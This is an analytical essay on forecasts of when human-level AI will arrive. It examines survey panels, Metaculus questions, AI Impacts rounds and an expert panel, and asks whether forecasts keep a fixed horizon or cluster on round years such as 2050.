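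The group's median date moved from 2062 to 2076. Its horizon grew from 46 years to 57, and its drift was about 4, far above the 1 that a fixed horizon would produce. This is surprising because both versions of the survey asked about distances from the present, so a respondent who repeated their three 2016 numbers in 2019 would have produced a fixed horizon without intending to. If all respondents had done this, the group date would have moved to about 2065.

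However, the change was not statistically significant, and the sample was probably too small to show whether researchers keep to a fixed date or a fixed horizon. If a 14-year change isn't significant at the 5% level, the standard error is probably at least 7 years. Over the 3.35 years between the surveys, the forecasts of a group with a fixed date and a group with a fixed horizon would move only 3.35 years apart. To tell the groups apart four times out of five, Zhang and colleagues would have needed a standard error of about 1.2 years, which would take around 35 times as many people, or some 1,700 matched researchers. With the same 49 people, the surveys would need to be about twenty years apart.

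Of the people who replied a second time, 14% had studied for their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply again. In Zhang and colleagues' new 2019 sample, researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI much sooner than those who had studied in North America, so the panel's dates may be later than those of the full 2016 group. The difference in where people studied doesn't explain the move from 2062 to 2076, since the same 49 people gave both dates, but people whose views had changed might have been more or less willing to answer again.

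The new sample shows why it is useful to follow individuals. Its median was 2060, against 2058 for the whole 2016 group, so the predicted date seems to have barely changed. But the forecasts of the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues followed moved seven times as far. Chance could explain the difference between the two results, and so could the slightly easier definition in the new sample's question.

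### The same people with a different definition

Forecasters can also appear to change their minds because the question changed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 169 people forecast catastrophic risks. Hadshar, who worked with the institute to write up the tournament's AI forecasts, compares them with the answers many of the same people gave in a survey between November 2022 and February 2023.

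In the tournament, the superforecasters, who had good track records on shorter-term questions, gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, and about a 75% chance that he would do so by 2100. In the survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. If both questions were about the same event, the probability for 2070 should be at least as high as the one for 2050. The experts' answers were inconsistent in the same way, with 45.5% for 2050 in the tournament and 25% for 2070 in the survey.

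The survey used a more demanding definition, in which cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a comparable degree. It also included more people, since 78 superforecasters answered it and at most 31 of them had answered the tournament question. Only the tournament rewarded accuracy. Any of these differences could have lowered the figure. An analyst who ignored them would conclude that the superforecasters had moved their forecasts of human-level AI decades later within a few months, just as the release of ChatGPT was leading many other people to move theirs earlier.

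### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting platform whose users can change their predictions as often as they like, so the group median is continually updated. Its two long-running questions about general AI both date from 2020, and neither quite describes a machine that can do the intellectual work people do.

The weaker question is the work of a user called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system must

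- hold a conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a version of Turing's test;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentence puzzles that require common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, read from images, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

The stricter question requires a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose the machine, high scores on academic questions and programming problems, and the robotic skill to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions.

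Metaculus has changed the wording of both questions. The weaker one was first titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and had the same four tests. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the later wording, which changes only the title and part of the introduction. The change to the stricter question may matter more. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies that question for a prediction market, requires at least 75% in every academic subject as well as an average of 90%. By March 2026, the text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* required only the average. If Manifold's version is the older one, as seems likely, Metaculus made its question easier, which could have brought the forecast date closer even if AI progress had not sped up.

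The medians below come from several dates. The median for the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), is from July 2025, and the median for the stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is from February 2025. The last row comes from a list of Metaculus questions that has no reliable date, so its horizons are ranges. The list must be later than 15 May 2026 because it includes the outcome of a question about that day.

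| Date of the forecast | Weaker question | Horizon in years | Stricter question | Horizon in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 5–6 | 2040 | 17–18 | Hadshar |
| February 2025 | – | – | April 2030 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 | – | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
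| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 | October 2032 | 6.2 | Metaculus |
| After mid-May 2026 | September 2027 | 0.9–1.3 | November 2030 | 4.1–4.5 | Metaculus |

The weaker question's date was in 2028 in both October 2022 and July 2026, while the horizon shrank from more than five years to two. That pattern resembles Kurzweil's or Legg's. From July 2025 to July 2026, however, the horizons were 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1 years, and the date moved 16 months later in about 12 months, as if the crowd always expected weakly general AI in two years. The pattern depends on the period examined because the date moved earlier after 2022 and then returned to where it started.

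The undated forecast from 2026 fits a roughly stable date better than a two-year horizon. Its date of September 2027 is within about a year of the others, but it was at most 16 months away. Whether this forecast came before or after the July one, the median moved by almost a year within a few months. That shift is small compared with the crowd's uncertainty. In July 2025, the middle half of the probability stretched from December 2025 to May 2030.

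Earlier forecasts show that the apparently fixed date of 2028 begins just after a large jump. One team in the 2022 tournament noted that the weaker question's median had come six years closer that year, which would put it at about 2034 beforehand. The stricter question jumped further. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported a move from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a single year, apparently from 2022 to 2023. A habit of repeating a date or a horizon would not produce this drift of about −26. Such drift is also a poor basis for extrapolation. One person fitted a line to the Metaculus forecasts from early 2022 onwards and found that the forecast arrival date and the current date would coincide on 31 October 2023.

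The stricter question's date later moved the other way, from April 2030 (as of February 2025) to June 2033 (as of October 2025). Between October 2022 and July 2026 it moved about eight years earlier overall, so it fits neither a fixed date nor a fixed horizon.

The two-year horizons on the weaker question have some mundane explanations. In July 2025 forecasters put a 25% chance on arrival before 28 December 2025, and they had a reason to move their dates later when that day passed without an announcement. The tests may also delay the question's resolution. A developer whose model has read much of the web would struggle to show that it had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, and few companies have much to gain from testing a model on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus will settle the question on a demonstration, or on a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass all four tests.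 If nobody provides either, the forecast date can keep moving later however quickly AI improves.

Metaculus also only partly solves the problem of a changing crowd. The stricter question had about 1,500 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,900 in 2026, so at least a fifth of the later group had joined since. Some of the earlier forecasters may never have updated their predictions. A person who enters a forecast once and forgets about it keeps the same date, but this doesn't show the steadiness of someone who reviews their forecast every year.

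Cotra published her reasons when she revised her date, but the Metaculus crowd offers little explanation. The site lets users list and vote on "key factors", but these are hard to accept as real reasons for the forecasts. In October 2025 the list for the weaker question included a joke about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, which had 22 votes. In March 2026 the factors marked as bringing general AI earlier on the stricter question included strong US regulation of AI companies, with 52 votes, and a collapse in their funding, with 16, although both seem more likely to delay it.

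## Expert surveys from 1972 to 2026

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and everyone on the older lists chose to make a prediction in public. Surveyors can instead write to everyone in a defined group, such as everyone who published at a conference, and ask the group the same question again years later. Most repeated surveys reach different people each time, but they can still test the complaint that AI researchers as a group always expect human-level AI to be the same number of years away.

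### Michie's three bands

The earliest survey Muehlhauser found is from 1972. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The percentages add to 101 because of rounding.

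Bands this wide omit most of the detail needed to test for clustering. The range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala tested crosses the boundary at 20, so anywhere from none to 59% of the respondents could fall within it. The last band groups someone who expected such machines in 2030 with someone who expected them in 3000. The respondents also don't seem to have said how confident they were.

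The group's median was somewhere between 20 and 50 years away, which means between 1992 and 2022. If the answers in the middle band were spread evenly across it, the median was

20 + 30 × (50 − 27)/32 ≈ 42 years

away, or about 2014.

The survey suggests that the famous early predictions were unusual. All six predictions from before 1980 on AI Impacts' list were for less than 30 years ahead, whereas 42% of Michie's group expected to wait more than 50 years. If the six had come from random members of Michie's group, the chance that all of them would be for 50 years or less is only about 4% (0.58⁶). However, most of the six came before 1972, and the field may have grown more cautious by the time of the survey. The optimistic 27% were wrong by 1992. The most cautious group did better, but "more than 50 years" gives no specific date to plot.

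Muehlhauser knew of no other survey on the subject until 2005. Several followed from 2009 onwards, including one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013. The best series for testing whether predictions stay a fixed number of years away began in 2016.

### From 45 years to 18

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times. It asks one group when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that scientific work continues without major disruption. Zhang and colleagues repeated this question. AI Impacts asks a separate group a similar question about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

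*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates for the first three rounds. AI Impacts carried out the fourth in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for that round appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The dates below are the years by which the combined forecast reaches 50% probability.

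| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | Horizon in years | All occupations | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

If researchers had kept to a 45-year horizon, in 2024 they would have predicted that AI could do all tasks by 2069. Their actual prediction was 2042, 27 years earlier.

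A fixed date doesn't fit all four rounds either. The predicted date for all tasks moved earlier by only about 0.2 years per calendar year between 2016 and 2022, then by about 10 years per calendar year between 2022 and 2023, and about 4 between 2023 and 2024. For all occupations, the horizon grew by 22 years before it began to shrink.

The horizon shrank by a quarter between the last two large surveys, from 24 years to 18. Both figures are within the range of 15 to 25 years, so both surveys match the claim that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Someone who saw only the latest survey could easily conclude that the old pattern had held.

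The longer comparison fits the claim better. If the median for Michie's group was 42 years, a rough estimate, the horizon barely changed between 1972 and 2016, and the predicted date moved later by about 1.1 years per calendar year. The 1972 median could have been anywhere from 20 to 50 years away, which puts the drift between 0.9 and 1.6. AI Impacts also set a higher standard, since a computer could have the intelligence of an adult human and still cost more than one. Still, the date moved at least 39 years later in 44 years, so a nearly fixed horizon is plausible for that period. If so, the horizon was about forty years, well outside the famous range, and it stopped being fixed after 2016.

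### Branwen's argument from the first two rounds

The writer Gwern Branwen used these surveys as evidence against the Maes–Garreau law in 2022, when only the first two rounds were available. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave the second round's date as 2059, or 37 years away, which AI Impacts later revised to 2060. Branwen pointed out that if people always put human-level AI safely beyond their own retirement, the date should have moved from 2061 to 2067, eight years later than the reported 2059.

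The strict law implies a fixed date for each person. But it implies a fixed horizon for the group if each survey reaches new people of about the same ages as the last group, because their retirements will always be about the same distance away. Branwen didn't believe the law and meant the argument for people who did. If they thought forecasters always push the date back, they also had to accept that something since 2016 had shifted researchers' predictions by almost a decade.

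Another reader checked whether researchers' predicted dates were related to their years of experience, since AI Impacts hadn't collected ages. The reader found little or no relationship, and more experienced researchers tended slightly toward longer horizons, the opposite of what the law implies.

Another reader concluded from the same two dates that most researchers had not significantly updated on the previous five years of progress. The two readers used different benchmarks. The researchers' new date was eight years earlier than a fixed horizon would imply, but only two years earlier than their previous date, or one year after the revision. Branwen's argument therefore works well against someone who already believes in a fixed horizon, but it is weak evidence that AI progress had surprised researchers by 2022.

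Branwen wondered whether the change was a one-time shock caused by the success of larger models, and calculated that if the change kept repeating, the horizon would reach zero around 2050. The next two rounds showed much larger changes, and the same calculation from the 2016 and 2024 surveys puts that date around 2030. An extrapolation that moves by twenty years within two surveys is of little use as a forecast, but the later rounds considerably strengthen the case against a fixed horizon.

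### Did the group change?

Each round reaches mostly new people, so the date could have moved because the group changed. In 2023 AI Impacts drew respondents from six publication venues, up from two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the added venues had similar opinions to the rest. Among respondents who were asked for a number of years, answers about all tasks also changed between 2022 and 2023 by far more than chance would be likely to produce (*p* = 0.0001).

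Where researchers studied has a bigger effect. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than other respondents did. But raising their share by 20 percentage points would have moved the combined date by only about two years.

Who replies may also bias the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A bias towards optimists could make every date in the table too early, but it would have to become much stronger between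 rounds to explain the trend.

Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the surveys draw on. If these researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, the field's horizon may have shrunk even faster than the table suggests.

### Why some narrower dates moved later

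AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do narrower tasks. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, the predicted dates for 15 had moved later and those for three had moved earlier, although the date for all tasks together had moved 14 years earlier by 2023.

The method may explain some of this. AI Impacts fits curves that begin on the day of the survey, so the combined forecast for a task can never be in the past. It also kept every task in the survey, whether or not it thought AI had already achieved it. If researchers in 2016 expected machines to master a task by 2021, the 2023 forecast had to be later, even if machines could already do the task. Short forecasts will therefore tend to look as though researchers keep postponing them. The date by which machines will master all tasks is much less affected if it is decades away.

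### The same researchers, a different question

All these dates depend heavily on whether the question asks for a probability or a number of years. As in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, some respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and the others gave numbers of years for fixed probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers about all tasks from the 2023 survey.

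| Years given | Median probability | Probability given | Median number of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 10% | 5 years |
| 20 years | 30% | 50% | 20 years |
| 40 years | 50% | 90% | 50 years |

Researchers asked when the probability would reach 50% said in 20 years. Those asked for the probability at fixed horizons gave 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question at random, so a difference this large almost certainly comes from the wording.

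When AI Impacts combined the answers to each version of the question, the combined forecast was 17 years for people who supplied years and 34 for people who supplied probabilities, and both versions together gave 24. Whether researchers in 2023 expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years therefore depends on how they were asked.

If every researcher had a settled forecast in mind, the two versions would have produced about the same date. At least some of them must have worked out an answer as they filled in the form, which would leave room for anchoring. For example, the people who had to give probabilities might have started from the printed "10 years".

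AI Impacts varied whether people supplied years or probabilities, not which years were printed, so the gap doesn't show that the printed years influenced the answers. To test that, it would have to give people different years, perhaps 10, 20 and 40 for some and 20, 50 and 100 for others, and compare the resulting dates. Other explanations fit the gap just as well. People who have to name a number of years might count forward from today and stop too soon, as LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiments suggest, which would make their dates too early. People who have to judge a particular deadline might give low probabilities out of caution, which would make the dates too late. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate.

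The framing effect also can't easily explain why the horizon shrank, because AI Impacts combined both framings in every round. Even the longer of the two horizons in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 37-year horizon it reported for 2022.

### Round distances that moved

Researchers who answered with a number of years seem to have rounded heavily. Adamczewski gives the median and the 15th and 85th percentile answers for each of the six such questions about all tasks or all occupations. Of these 18 numbers, 16 are multiples of five, and the other two are 2 and 7.

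The median answer of exactly 20 years for all tasks could be a considered estimate that people rounded, though it looks a lot like the stock figure that critics complain about. The round numbers also changed between surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for all occupations in 2016 were 50, 100 and 200 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100, so the 50% answer fell by 30 years in seven years. These are people's own answers, before any curve fitting, so they are also a useful check that the horizon really shrank.

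AI Impacts got a similar horizon for 2023 without asking for a date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years. This is some evidence that "about twenty years" was more than a phrase that came to mind, although the calculation also uses rough guesses. For example, someone who joined five years ago and guesses that the area has covered a fifth of the distance since then will get exactly 20 more years.

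### All tasks and all occupations

The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. In 2023 the predicted date for all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Yet the date for occupations was more than fifty years later in all four rounds.

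Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possibilities:

- only the question about tasks came with the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted;
- people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks";
- people may have answered the question about occupations as if it were about when employers would adopt the machines, although the wording ruled this out;
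- thinking about particular occupations first may have changed their answers.

The last possibility is the most relevant to anchoring. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it. Their answer for all occupations could hardly be earlier than the date they had just given for that occupation.

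Researchers who started from that date might have anchored on it, but they might also have reasoned better than those who answered about tasks and never had to think of a hard case. AI Impacts could find out more by preparing respondents the same way for both questions. The gap shows that researchers' dates are unstable, but it doesn't show which date is distorted.

### How three answers become one date

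Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts turned these into a single date, 2047, in two steps, so no researcher had to name that year.

In the first step, it fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points but usually misses the third, sometimes by a lot. For example, one researcher gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%, which raises the odds several hundredfold. Adamczewski replaced these curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. Many individual fits improved, but the combined date barely changed.

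In the second step, AI Impacts averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and looked for the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski used the median probability instead. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 95%, 40% and 15% for the same year. AI Impacts' method would choose that year because the average is 50%, but Adamczewski's would choose a later one because the median is 40%.

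Averaging the years themselves would be misleading because a few researchers gave enormous numbers. When researchers were asked how many years it would take for machines to have an even chance of mastering all occupations, the average answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

The choice between mean and median affects the ends of the forecast more than the middle. With the mean, the chance that machines can do every occupation doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of researchers give it a low probability even centuries ahead. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

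His most consequential choice was to treat the questions about tasks and occupations as two ways of asking the same thing. He pooled the answers, weighting each question equally, and got a 50% date of 2073. When he kept the questions separate, his dates were very similar to the published ones, so pooling seems to account for most of the 26-year difference from 2047.

Someone testing for a fixed horizon might compare AI Impacts' date from 2016, which was 2061, with Adamczewski's pooled date for 2023, which was 2073. The horizon would grow from 45 years to 50, and they might conclude that researchers had kept postponing human-level AI, even though the horizon for all tasks almost halved on the unpooled method.

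Smaller differences in processing can also shift the estimated date. Zhang and colleagues put the 2016 group's date at 2058, three years earlier than AI Impacts did. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys, so a change of method might explain part of the move from 2047 to 2042. Such a change is very unlikely to explain a fall in the horizon from 45 years to 18.

A single date also hides how much researchers disagree. In 2023, among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines mastering all tasks, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. Yet only 10% of those who answered a separate question thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing. The range is very wide for people who are supposed to be repeating a shared number, and most of them seem unaware of how much they disagree.

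Later writers who mention a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that mentioned either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations. He would rather people quoted two points from his pooled forecast, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and says they can round these to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything of value. Rounding is sensible given the uncertainty, but it adds two round-year forecasts that no researcher chose to the record for anyone who later collects the rounded version.

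## Round years: 2030, 2040 and 2050

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often predictions of human-level AI fall on round years. The evidence is informal, such as Open Philanthropy's remark that the forecasts on Grace's chart cluster around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts did not report a count of final digits for the MIRI list.

Whipple's index, the census measure of heaping, would be a simple way to measure this clustering. Suppose 24 of 50 forecasters choose a round year, meaning one ending in 0 or 5. That is 48% of them, 2.4 times the 20% expected if opinion were spread smoothly, so the index is 240. We can also estimate how many forecasters rounded. If a fraction *r* always round and the rest choose a round year one time in five, then *r* + (1 − *r*)/5 = 0.48, so *r* is 35%.

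The benchmark of one fifth works only if the dates are spread over decades. If everyone expects human-level AI between 2028 and 2032, with 2030 the most likely year, 2030 will get more than a fifth of the dates even without rounding. It is safer to compare each round year with its neighbours, for example 2050 with 2048, 2049, 2051 and 2052.

The count should also use the forecasters' own words, because taking midpoints can hide round years or create them. For example, taking the midpoint of Vinge's two bounds hides round years, while a 2010 prediction of "within fifty years" becomes 2035.

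### A survey with a free choice of year

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 suits this question well because respondents could pick any single year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they defined human-level AI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents for the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

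They approached about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43 responses);
- AGI: people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (72);
- EETN: members of the Greek association for AI (26);
- TOP100: the hundred most cited living AI researchers (29).

The table gives each group's median answers and those from three slightly earlier surveys that AI Impacts lists. One is Kruel's set of interviews, in which 20 people gave all three dates, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*.

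| Group | When asked | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference | 2009 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence conference | 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviewees | 2011–12 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| PT-AI | November 2012 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | December 2012 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | April 2013 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | May 2013 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

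Of the 21 medians, 15 end in 0 or 5, which gives an index of 357. At the 50% point, six of the seven medians end in 0 or 5. A significance test would be misleading because the three medians in each row come from the same people, and some people belonged to more than one group.

In the Müller–Bostrom survey, seven of the 12 medians end in 0 or 5, but only one of the 12 averages does. We would expect this difference if many respondents chose round years. A median is either one respondent's answer or halfway between two, while an average combines all the answers, so it can fall on any year even if every respondent chose a round one.

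Even the exceptions might come from round answers. When a group has an even number of answers, its median is the average of the middle two. If these were 2045 and 2050, the median would be 2047.5, which rounds up to the PT-AI group's 2048. The medians of 2023 and 2093 could have arisen the same way. All three medians end in 3 or 8, but this could be a coincidence because a fifth of all years do.

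Across the four groups, 163 responses gave a year for the 50% point, and their median was 2040, so at least 82 were for 2040 or earlier. If 36 of these came from the AGI group, which is half its members, the other 46 must have come from the remaining three groups. Those groups had medians of 2048 and 2050, so at most 48 of their members can have chosen a year before 2048, and hardly any of them can have chosen a year from 2041 to 2047.

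Alternatively, more than half the AGI group may have chosen 2040 or earlier. Their median could then be 2040 only if several of them chose exactly that year. So either the groups largely skipped the early and middle 2040s or a number of people picked 2040 itself, and both look like rounding. Müller and Bostrom say the overall median means that half the respondents gave a year before 2040 and half a later one, which leaves out anyone who answered 2040.

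### Years or distances

The survey also helps distinguish round years from round distances. In December 2012, 2040 was 28 years away, and in the spring of 2013, 2050 was 37 years away, and people don't commonly round to either number. If respondents had added a round distance such as thirty years to the current date, we would expect medians of 2042 or 2043.

Müller and Bostrom had asked for a year, however, and people may round whatever number they are asked for. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019) reports answers given in 2018 as the number of years from then. Across five scenarios of increasingly capable AI, the median times to a 50% chance were 10, 25, 32.5, 50 and 50 years. Counted from 2018, the round figures of 25 and 50 years give 2043 and 2068, which are not round years. The median of 32.5 could be the average of two middle answers of 30 and 35, since the number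 of complete responses, 164, was even.

When the researchers combined the responses into aggregate forecasts, the same five distances became 11.63, 24.76, 33.16, 50.42 and 56.46 years, which hid most of the rounding. The well-known AI Impacts dates, such as 2047 and 2061, are useless for counting round years for the same reason. They come from fitted curves, as do the dates on Metaculus, so you can tell little from their last digits about what individuals wrote down.

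The shorter forecasts in the table are less round. Only three of the seven medians for a 10% chance end in 0 or 5, compared with 12 of the 14 for 50% and 90%. People may think more precisely about close dates, or they may think of them as a number of years away. The AGI group's median of 2022, for example, was exactly ten years away.

### How a median gets stuck

A group's median is 2050 when fewer than half the answers are earlier than 2050 and more than half are 2050 or earlier. If only 1% of people answer "2050", the share of earlier answers has to be between 49% and 50% for this to happen. If 20% answer "2050", that range widens to between 30% and 50%.

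Suppose 32 people in a group of 100 give dates before 2050, 20 say 2050, and 48 give later dates. Over the next few years, 16 of those who gave later dates change their forecasts to the 2030s. The median is still 2050 despite this large shift, because 48 people now give earlier dates and 32 give later ones. If three more people then switch to dates before 2050, the median drops to the latest date anyone gives before 2050, which could easily be 2045 or 2040.

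Rounding can therefore make a group's opinion appear fixed for years and then shift suddenly, even if its members change their minds at a steady rate. An unchanged median of 2050 in two successive surveys would be weak evidence that opinion had not changed. A better comparison would also give the shares of people who answered before 2050, exactly 2050 and after 2050.

### A poll with mostly round options

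The organiser of *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, held on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, asked by what year AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do. Voters had to choose from 21 positions on a scale. Two were "later" and "never", and the other 19 were these years:

2026, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2070, 2080, 2100, 2125, 2150, 2200, 2300.

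Thirteen of the 19 years offered end in 0 or 5. If people had picked among them at random, with no preference for round numbers, the index would have been 342, about the same as for the survey medians above. Anyone who expected human-level AI after 2037 had to give a round year or choose "later" or "never". Someone whose estimate was 2054, for example, had to choose 2050 or 2060.

The median was 2035, a round year, but the organiser estimated that it would have been about 2034 if voters could have picked any year. The poll's scale could have moved an individual voter's date further, by a decade or more for someone who expected human-level AI in the 2110s.

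The scale may also have influenced people through its midpoint, which the organiser had set at 2050. One commenter wrote that "25 years seems about right to me, but with huge uncertainty". Counted from 2025, that gives 2050, so the answer was a round number of years, a round year and the midpoint of the scale. It is unclear from the comment which of these, if any, the person started from.

Another commenter refused to give a median and used a random number generator to show why. It produced 133 years (2158) the first time and 58 years (2083) the second, and the commenter saw no reason to trust one date more than the other. People who feel this way but still answer a survey have to pick a number, and a round year at least looks like an approximation.

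### The 2026 expert panel

A more recent forecast also has a median on a round year. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

These dates are for a demanding version of human-level AI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The forecasts are for when more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists, which might be some time after it is first available.

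The dates are also conditional. The institute first asked how likely the panel was to agree on this before 2100, and both groups gave a median of 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming that it happens. So 2050 is not the year by which the typical expert gives the event a 50% chance.

We can estimate the unconditional median from the experts' other answers. An expert who gives the event an 80% chance reaches 50% overall when the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% about halfway between, around 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough because it treats several group medians as one person's answers. Still, the condition moves the date by about seven or eight years, which is more than the five years that rounding to the nearest decade could move it.

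The range from 2039 to 2065 seems to describe a typical expert's own uncertainty, and the summary does not show how much the experts' medians differed. Results from an earlier stage of the same panel suggest that they differed a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half the total variation in forecasts, and individual uncertainty for the other half. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave a 30% chance.

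### What people mean by "2050"

A person who predicts "2050" might have calculated that year or might just mean "around the middle of the century". Researchers who study other kinds of surveys have formal ways to describe the difference.

*Truth and memory* (2013) models how smokers report the number of cigarettes they smoked. In the model, each person either reports the remembered number exactly or rounds it to the nearest 5, 10 or 20, so somebody who remembers 14 cigarettes could report 14, 15, 10 or 20. Under the same rule, a forecaster whose best estimate is 2054 could answer 2054, 2055, 2050 or 2060. An analyst who sees only "2050" can't tell how coarsely the forecaster rounded, but might learn something from the same person's other answers. Somebody who gives 2030, 2050 and 2100 is probably rounding more coarsely than somebody who gives 2033, 2050 and 2088.

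The degree of rounding can also depend on the number itself. *Sex, lies and self-reported counts* (2014) explains that when it does, analysts can't treat the answers as exact. The survey medians above may have this problem, since the later dates were more often round. The paper's model also allows for answers that are close to a favored number but not equal to it, which a count of final digits would miss.

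On another view, a round answer represents a range. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) credits the economist Charles Manski with the idea that people who face ambiguity may only be able to put bounds on what they expect. A forecaster might be fairly confident that human-level AI will arrive between 2040 and 2060 but have no real opinion about when in that period. "2050" is then a reasonable summary, and pressing the forecaster for a more exact year would add no information.

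Rounding does have a cost, but for distant dates it is small. Rounding to the nearest decade moves a date by at most five years, and if every error within that limit is equally likely, the standard deviation is 10/√12 = 2.9 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's typical expert has a middle range of 26 years, which for a bell curve means a standard deviation of about 19.3 years. If the rounding error is unrelated to the rest, the two combine to give

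√(19.3² + 2.9²) ≈ 19.5 years.

Rounding has made the forecast about 1% less precise.

Rounding was common in a German wage survey but caused little of the misreporting. *On the Extent, Correlates, and Consequences of Reporting Bias in Survey Wages* (2024) compares respondents' stated wages with administrative records. About 60% rounded to the nearest €500, but when the researchers excluded the round answers, the share who under-reported fell only from 24.5% to 23.1%, and the share who over-reported from 70.5% to 70.3%.

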